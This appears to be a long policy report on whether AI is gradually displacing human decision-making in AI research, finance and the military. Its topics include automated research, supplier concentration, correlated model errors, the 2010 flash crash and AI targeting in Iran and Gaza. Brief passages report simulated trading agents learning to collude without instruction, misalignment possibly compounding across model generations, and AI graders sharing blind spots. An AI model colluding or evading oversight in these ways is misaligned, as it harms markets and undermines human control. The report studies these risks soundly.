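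Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. Its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where an employee had taken an unproductive path, then asked several models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of the best available model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

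The researchers had chosen moments when the human decision was poor. At another 127 moments, when the human decision was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten were poor, the model would do better in about 24 per cent of cases (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). Letting the model make every decision would therefore probably make the research worse, but asking it for suggestions when a project was stuck could help.

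In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A different model did about as well on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to settle what agents can do, but they suggest agents can complete every technical step and still produce research that experts would not accept.

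OpenAI used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI to sort the text that its agents produced. The list separates deciding what to do from designing, building and running it. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision can take few words. An agent might write 50,000 words of code and one sentence recommending which experiment to run next. If the researcher followed that recommendation, the sentence could influence the project more than the code.

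Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. If they let Claude draw up the shortlist, Claude would gain what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, even if people still approved every project.

OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, AI would have much of the control over research aims that OpenAI says people have today.

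### Has AI sped up AI progress?

Anthropic's staff give the highest estimates. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research employees thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, some were claiming in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

Work on individual tasks can speed up far more than the research as a whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days of the work ten times as fast. The project still takes 28 days, because people need 20 days for the rest. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Anthropic says it has already run into this problem with code review.

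Anthropic's formal assessments are also more cautious than the polls. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

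METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar figure after studying Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's denial of a doubling, but the interval is too wide to rule one out.

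METR had access to staff and unpublished data, but Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The tests also favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement. Still, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR found that this conclusion had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

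AI progress could speed itself up, because better models help researchers build better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

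Suppose a new model scores one point higher and increases research output by some percentage. In recent years, 1 per cent more research effort has gone along with about 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points on the index. For the first point to lead to at least one more, research output therefore has to rise by about 15 per cent:

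15 × 0.065 ≈ 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that researchers' productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff claimed that researchers have since become four times as productive, which would be 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, one extra point would lead to about 0.6 of another, which would lead to about 0.3, and the effect would fade.

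Researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. A few employees claimed more than that in Anthropic's October polls, but they were guessing, and newer models have also gained more points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even a fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate. But the return per point seems to be rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could hold it back.

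The acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. Software and mathematics are easy to check automatically, so AI might improve quickly at both but much more slowly at running a hospital or judging a court case. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. In that case, automated research at a few developers would not necessarily make people replaceable elsewhere, so it would not by itself show that AI in a few institutions is enough for gradual disempowerment.

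How fast AI research advances is also separate from who directs it. The pace could triple while researchers still chose every aim, or a shortage of chips could keep it slow even if researchers let AI choose the aims. Faster progress matters to disempowerment mainly because it would leave courts, legislatures and the public less time to respond to each new model.

### How many organisations depend on the same developers?

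Companies' spending on access to large language models is concentrated on three suppliers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of this spending in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The total for these three alone is about 2,800, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

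By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share was 50 per cent in 2023, so a leading supplier can lose its position within two years. This may not mean that switching is easy, because the market grew quickly and many new customers may have chosen Anthropic or Google from the start. Someone who uses a chatbot to edit emails can change supplier easily, but a company that has written thousands of instructions for one model and tested its software with it has to redo much of that work.

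Market share is also a poor guide to what customers let the models decide. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, with companies building it directly into their workflows. An automated interaction could involve deciding an insurance claim or putting dates into the same format.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) gives more detail on 58 customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that two of them said employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two-thirds said they had hired less because of AI. Ten had hired more. At one law firm, junior lawyers got less drafting practice because AI wrote some first drafts, so the firm had them correct the drafts alongside senior colleagues. These customers may not be typical, but they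 show how an organisation can lose the skills it would need to return work to people without dismissing anyone.

Software may spread this dependence to people who have never used an AI product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes 2.6 million public code changes on GitHub each week, or 4.5 per cent of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A bank that bans AI could still run programs that Claude helped to write, though it would not need Claude to keep running them, and its engineers could inspect the code.

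An organisation that uses a model every day depends more directly on the model's developer, which can change the model, raise the price or refuse certain uses. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that even a government can face limits on how it uses a model.

### When many organisations make the same mistake

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

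An example based on their hiring model shows why. Three people apply to two firms, and only one applicant is strong. The firms choose in random order, and each hires one person. A human recruiter ranks the strong applicant first 50 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. When either does not rank her first, she is equally likely to come second or third.

| How the firms choose | Chance that either hires the strong candidate |
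|---|---|
| Each has its own recruiter | 81% |
| One has a recruiter and the other uses the algorithm | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 80% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. They miss the strong candidate whenever she comes third, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the second recruiter judges the candidates independently and can pick the strong one if the first recruiter missed her.

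Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm. Switching raises its chance of hiring her from 41 to 47.5 per cent if its rival has a recruiter, and from 37.5 to 40 per cent if its rival uses the algorithm. But once both have switched, each has a 40 per cent chance, slightly below the 41 per cent they had when both used recruiters. A sufficiently accurate algorithm, though, would improve the overall result even if both firms used it.

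Monoculture can do much more harm to the people an algorithm misjudges. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all adopt the same model, and it wrongly rejects just 5 per cent, all three reject one in 20. None of the lenders has become larger, but a good applicant rejected by one can no longer get a loan by trying another.

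Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task that involved matching CVs to jobs. Two models can get the same question wrong simply because it is hard, so the researchers also checked whether both gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

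Models from the same developer or with a similar design made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. A bank that replaces one leading model with another might therefore keep many of the same errors. We can't infer from the 60 per cent figure how often two banks would reject the same borrower, because it comes from leaderboard questions rather than loan decisions, and because people and models tend to choose some of the same wrong answers.

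Kim and colleagues also found that these shared errors can distort results when one model grades another, because the grader may accept an answer that is wrong in the same way as its own. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic using Claude to review Claude's code and to rate how much of the company's research Claude leads. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but theirs probably overlap less with Claude's.

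### Is broad adoption from a few suppliers a third case?

If most organisations used models from the same three developers, AI adoption would be broad, but a failure in a few companies could affect nearly everyone. Neither hypothesis about disempowerment quite fits such an economy.

Suppose 1,000 organisations have equal influence, so none is pivotal, and each lets AI settle 30 per cent of its important decisions. If they buy models in the proportions Menlo estimated, the largest supplier's models settle 12 per cent of all important decisions, and the three suppliers' models together settle 26 per cent.

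The 12 per cent figure is the share of decisions that a flaw in the largest supplier's models could affect. The supplier's deliberate influence would be smaller, because customers write their own instructions, and a hospital and an arms manufacturer can use the same model for opposite purposes. That influence would come mostly from how the models behave by default and what they refuse to do.

The two ways developers are pivotal could also combine. If AI did most of the research on new models and people no longer understood that research well, an unwanted tendency could pass from one model to the next and then to every customer. A customer would only have to make the ordinary choice to install the new version. Anthropic acknowledges that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

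This case would need a different remedy. If everyone relied on three suppliers, regulators could inspect those three companies instead of thousands of organisations that had each built their own systems, and one correction could reach every customer. But switching off a flawed model would disrupt everyone who relied on it, so regulators might hesitate to act when the flaw was most widespread.

The case also depends on how much customers rely on AI. If most use it for drafts that they read carefully, concentrated supply gives developers market power but does little to disempower anyone. But if customers have delegated their decisions to AI and lost the staff who used to make them, much of the economy could come to depend on a few developers that own none of it.

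### What do open-weight models change?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Once a customer has its own copy, the developer can't raise the price of that copy, change how it behaves or switch it off.

Open-weight models make suppliers easier to replace, even for organisations that don't use them, because a developer that charges too much could lose customers to a free alternative. But Menlo estimates that open-weight models accounted for only 11 per cent of companies' use of language models in 2025. An organisation also needs computers and skilled staff to run one, or has to pay another company to do it.

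Open-weight models do less to prevent shared mistakes. If a thousand organisations download the same model, they all get the same flaws, just as they would if they rented it. Some developers also train open-weight models on the output of leading commercial ones, which can pass on the commercial models' errors. Organisations can retrain their copies, but those that make only small changes will probably keep most of the original errors.

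Open weights also make some failures harder to correct. The developer of a rented model can fix it for every customer at once, but each owner of a downloaded copy has to install the fix, and some never will. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws it, but it still needs doctors who can read scans in case the model turns out to be wrong.

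## How far have large financial firms handed decisions to AI?

A bank chooses which decisions to give an AI model, whether it rents the model from a frontier developer or runs its own copy of an open-weight one. Those choices affect people who never deal with the bank, because lending and investment help determine which businesses can grow. If every lender in a region turns down new bakeries, only people with savings can open one.

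Lending is the most direct way financial firms influence where capital goes. Most trading moves existing shares between investors, and the issuing company receives nothing. But trading sets the share price, and a company with a high share price can raise more money by selling new shares. Asset managers also vote on directors and mergers with the shares they hold for clients. Letting AI time a fund's trades therefore gives it much less influence than letting it choose which companies to back.

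### Old and new automation

Financial firms let computers make decisions long before chatbots existed, and figures for AI in finance often mix old systems with new ones. A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "decline any payment above $5,000 from a new country". A machine-learning model finds its own rule in past data, so it might learn from a million old loans which combinations of income, debt and payment history tend to end in default. An agent built on a language model can plan and carry out a longer task, such as reading a company's accounts, looking up its competitors and drafting a loan proposal.

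Banks seem to have delegated more to machine-learning models than to AI agents. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), draft guidance from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, reports that several banks use machine-learning models to approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. Banks have generally been more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they find complex models hard to explain. The draft reports little evidence of fully autonomous trading by generative AI, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

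### What the surveys show

The best baseline is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of these firms, 75 per cent said they used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. They reported that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those uses were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2 per cent of all uses were fully autonomous.

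The 2 per cent figure is the share of AI uses that are fully autonomous, not the share of decisions. The typical large international bank in the survey had 49 uses of AI, so at that rate it would have about one fully autonomous use. That use could be sorting incoming emails or deciding every credit card application. Firms rated 16 per cent of their uses as highly important to their business or finances and 62 per cent as low importance, but these figures don't show how important the autonomous uses were.

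The survey also found that the industry mostly used older kinds of AI. The most common technique was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones. It accounted for 32 per cent of uses, while foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, accounted for 17 per cent.

The Bank of England planned its next survey for 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes the work as under way. Until the results appear, the nearest substitute is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre's executive director says four in five firms use AI at some level, but Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial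 services* describes a deep gap between early experiments and use across whole institutions.

The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites the Cambridge figures, in which 52 per cent of respondents from the financial sector reported actively adopting agents. This includes 29 per cent that were only running pilots and 23 per cent that were expanding their use of agents or transforming their business with them. Agents have clearly spread since the British survey, but the two surveys covered different firms and used different questions, so we can't use them to calculate how fast full autonomy is growing.

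Agents are also spreading among the largest firms. GFMA (2026), a trade association for global banks and other financial firms, writes that generative AI and agents are expanding its members' existing uses of AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that major banks are increasingly building agents into fraud detection and payments.

One large international bank gave the Financial Stability Board a more detailed account. Its AI agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, and fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud. The bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The case study doesn't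 give the number of proposals the analysts rejected, so their approval could be a formality.

### A loan, step by step

A small-business loan shows how people and AI can share a decision. Suppose a baker asks a bank for $200,000 to open a second shop. Before she applies, the bank's directors set the aim by deciding how much to lend to small businesses and what losses to accept. Credit staff then set limits, such as the maximum loan and the income a business needs for each dollar of repayments.

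A medium-sized bank described in the Financial Stability Board's draft uses generative AI to read a borrower's accounts and copy the figures into a loan proposal. The bank reports that the system extracts financial data with more than 80 per cent accuracy. At 80 per cent, a proposal with 50 figures would contain 10 errors. In the bank's tests, the system matched human reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and signs of fraud, but somebody still has to catch the system's own mistakes.

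The system then writes an explanation of the applicant's business and its risks. It can influence the decision this way without making it. If the draft says that the baker's sales fell last year but leaves out that she closed for two months to repair the roof, the approver may think the business is failing. At the medium-sized bank, credit approvers considered more than 70 per cent of the generated material useful for reference, and the time needed for a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes.

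A human approver then decides whether to lend. She can ask the baker about the fall in sales, or make an exception to the bank's limits if her authority allows it. The draft guidance advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, to keep approval from becoming a formality.

A bank may keep using AI after it makes a loan. A large regional bank told the Financial Stability Board that in 2022 its machine-learning models flagged over 95 per cent of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. It also said that more than 80 per cent of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default. Some of them would have recovered without help, so this doesn't show that the warnings prevented the defaults. The bank's staff, not the model, discussed solutions with the borrowers, such as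 a new repayment schedule.

A model may approve or decline a credit card application itself, so people influence the decision earlier, through choices such as the minimum score. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and its managers raise the minimum score, which lowers the approval rate from 60 to 50 per cent. That decision changes the outcome for 10,000 people, while an officer who overrules the model changes it for one. People could therefore keep substantial control over lending without reviewing individual applications, as long as they understand what the score measures and can change it.

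### The flash crash of May 2010

In fast markets, people can't review individual decisions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US markets, published a joint report on the crash that September.

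The report traces the fall to a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used an algorithm that tried each minute to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the minute before. It had no limit on price or time.

Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. They began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised trading volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes. The same investor had needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts in an earlier sale, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time.

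During 14 seconds near the bottom of the fall, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, too fast for anyone to judge each trade. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. People had designed the safeguard in advance, but nobody had to decide to use it that afternoon.

People regained control soon afterwards. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. In June, while still working out what had happened, regulators approved new rules that paused trading in a share after a sudden price change. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year.

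In 2010, thousands of trading decisions were made too fast for people to take part, but people still halted the market and changed its rules. It probably helped that people had written the rule the selling algorithm followed, so an engineer could find the instruction to sell at 9 per cent of trading volume and add a price limit. If a trading system had learned its strategy from data, people could still switch it off, but they might not know what to change before switching it back on.

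### Can trading algorithms learn to collude?

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that simulated trading programs could learn to act like a cartel, even though nobody had told them to and they could not communicate.

A simplified example shows why traders would benefit from colluding. Suppose a share costs $100, but two trading firms know that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

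| What the firms do | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete and buy 4,000 shares | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back and buy 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both firms earn more if they hold back, but each could earn even more in the short run by buying extra shares. If they trade repeatedly, the threat of renewed competition can prevent this. A firm that buys extra shares gains $2,250 once, but this then costs it $2,000 in every later round in which both compete.

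The programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations use a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate of the profit from each order size in each situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates from the result. The simulated market also has traders who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and a market maker, which sets the price and takes the other side of trades.

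The programs learned to collude in two ways. One arose when there was little random trading, so an unexpected price could reveal that a rival had placed a larger order. The programs learned to trade cautiously while prices looked normal and aggressively after an unusual price, which made it unprofitable for any of them to place larger orders than the others.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't detect a rival's order this way, but a shared learning error had a similar effect. A large order sometimes lost money only because random trades moved the price against it. The program then gave large orders a low rating and rarely tried them again, so the rating was seldom corrected, even though large orders were profitable on average. When all the programs made this error, they placed smaller orders and earned more than they would have under competition.

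This collusion also makes prices less informative. In the example, the final price of a share worth $112 is $106 when the firms hold back and $108 when they compete. The company would therefore raise less money if it sold new shares at the lower price. So trading programs could influence where capital goes even if none made investment decisions for the company.

The simulated market was much simpler than a real one. A small, fixed group of programs used the same learning method to trade one asset repeatedly, under conditions that stayed stable long enough for them to settle on a strategy. In real markets, firms use different systems, conditions change, and a new firm could profit by buying the shares that the others leave. The simulations show that collusion can emerge without intent, but not that any real firm's trading programs have colluded.

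If the programs did collude, regulators might struggle to respond, because competition law usually targets agreements between firms and there would be none. Each firm's managers could truthfully say they had only asked for profit. But the managers could still change the programs, and legislators could still change the law, so collusion alone would not show that people had lost control of the market.

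### Dependence on suppliers

Financial firms increasingly buy their AI from outside suppliers. Suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey, up from 17 per cent in 2022. In risk and compliance, they provided 64 per cent. When firms named their main suppliers of models, the top three received 44 per cent of the mentions, up from 18 per cent. The share of mentions doesn't measure how much work those suppliers' models do.

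Buying a model can also leave a firm with less understanding of its own decisions. In the survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of suppliers' models, while 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The Financial Stability Board's draft notes that a supplier may replace the model behind its product without adequate notice. A bank's lending decisions could then change even though nobody at the bank had changed its policy.

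The same draft advises firms that use a supplier's AI for important and risky work to plan for losing that supplier. They could switch to another supplier's AI, as they could under the EU's rules on supplier contracts. Staying able to provide the service manually costs more, because the firm has to keep paying and training people for work that AI normally does.

Regulators don't yet have a clear view of this dependence. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed its member authorities and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect data on AI adoption, but they define AI differently, and most of their reporting exercises are voluntary for firms. Only a few ask how critical firms' purchased AI is. The report concludes that firms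 seemed to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions, but warns that growing use could create critical dependencies.

### Instability or lost influence?

Financial instability and lost human influence are different harms. The 2008 financial crisis caused enormous damage even though people had made the important decisions, and people could lose influence over finance without any crisis. Suppose lenders' models learn that companies with few employees repay more reliably, and gradually direct credit towards them. The banks would make money, but capital would move from companies that employ people to automated ones. If neither the banks' directors nor the public could change this, they would have lost influence over an important part of the economy while the financial system looked healthy.

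The evidence so far shows a risk of instability much more clearly than a loss of human influence. Automated trading worsened a real crash, and shared models could lead many firms to sell the same assets at once. People still set the aims of lending and trading, and they sometimes refuse to use AI. One large international bank told the Financial Stability Board that it had postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because it didn't consistently outperform the existing system in tests.

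But financial authorities are also much more likely to notice instability than lost influence, because preventing instability is their job. The Financial Stability Board wants them to monitor four main weaknesses: dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risks, and problems with models, data and governance. Monitoring these would not reveal a steady shift of credit that left every bank profitable. The lack of evidence for lost influence is therefore less reassuring than it would be if someone had looked for it directly.

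AI agents could make it harder for people to keep control. The draft guidance says people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, and suggests that other AI systems do some of the monitoring. The final version, published in October 2026, calls for closer human oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The final version also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts. The guidance isn't binding, so banks can decide how far to follow it.

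Lost skills could also make delegation hard to reverse. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, lists "collective forgetting" of how to intervene manually among the main risks, but it doesn't measure whether firms have already lost these skills. The problem could be large at a bank like the one that cut the time for a preliminary loan proposal from over a day to 15 minutes. If the old method took eight hours of actual work and the bank cut its drafting staff in proportion, it would need 32 times as many people to return to that method.

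## How far have militaries and governments handed decisions to AI?

Only a few organisations in any country can arrest or bomb people, so armed forces and government departments are the strongest case for the narrow hypothesis, that AI in a few powerful institutions is enough for disempowerment. A bank that lets AI choose its borrowers can change which businesses survive, but it can't use force. Leaders have always needed many willing people to use force on their behalf, which has limited what they could do with it.

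A single refusal can matter, as it did in September 1983, when a Soviet computer and satellite system reported that five American nuclear missiles were approaching. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to notify his superiors, but he declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes his decision as an act of disobedience and questions whether military AI systems could allow similar disobedience.

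A military can use AI to do office work, analyse intelligence, nominate targets, or decide whether to strike. Petrov worked in analysis, so a military that automated analysis could lose the protection that people like him provide, even if it never let a machine fire a weapon.

### The Pentagon's strategy and its office chatbot

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets up seven leading projects. One will develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Under the memo, the military should also be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

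Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". His memo requires officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but not how often people overrule it. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano argue that the push to put commercial models on military networks amounts to a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

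So far, the Pentagon's most widely used AI product mainly helps with office work. GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025, gives staff access to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another official, so the two officials were probably counting different things.

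BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that staff use the GenAI.mil portal for memos, slides and award nominations, and that some doubt it can do much more. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that staff have also built more than 100,000 AI agents with it, but that number doesn't show what the agents are allowed to do. Losing GenAI.mil would delay a lot of paperwork, but it probably wouldn't stop the military from fighting. The Pentagon plans to extend such AI models to its secret and top-secret networks, where staff could use them for more consequential work.

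### Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System is much closer to decisions about force. It began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage and is now a general command system. It had more than 20,000 users in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

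Maven combines and analyzes data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and places the military must not strike. It then recommends which weapon to use against each target. During the war with Iran, Anthropic's Claude also ranked targets and supplied their coordinates, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reports by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Humans still made the final decision to strike, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026).

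The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The officials have not published how many of these targets were proposed by Maven and how many had been chosen by planners before the war.

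Whether human approval was a real check depends partly on how long people had to review each target. Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one US Army corps reportedly needed only about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting staff from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time, the same as the loan officer had for each of the 400 files.

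The actual pace in Iran was much slower. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, they would have 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which would give them roughly an hour or more for each. The real number of reviewers isn't public, and they also had to consider recommendations that never became strikes. The number of strikes alone therefore doesn't show that approval was nominal.

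Even a reviewer with enough time can approve a bad target if the information is wrong. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. People familiar with the findings said the military had used outdated coordinates from its own intelligence agency, although public satellite images showed a wall had separated the school from a neighbouring military site since about 2017. The error suggests that nobody compared the coordinates with recent images carefully enough, and a faster targeting process leaves less time to do so. It doesn't establish that Maven chose the school.

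The US military's early use of AI gives little reason to assume that AI protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, but that doesn't show AI caused the increase.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes will win the war, and he thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning. This resembles Christiano's warning about institutions that pursue what they can measure. But people made this mistake long before AI, and in this case they still chose the aim.

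### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area and time in which a weapon may attack certain kinds of targets by itself, so a person doesn't have to approve every strike.

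The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. It concerns the design and use of weapons and barely covers systems that recommend targets to people, so officers could approve a target list by reflex and still comply with it.

The 2026 strategy memo doesn't mention the directive, but it orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the department could weaken it without a vote in Congress.

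### Israel, Ukraine and China

The strongest evidence of humans approving AI decisions in name only comes from Israel. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person working eight hours a day could approve the whole list in 26 days.

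Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that Lavender had a false positive rate of 10 per cent. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed, but most are anonymous and outsiders cannot check them against the military's records.

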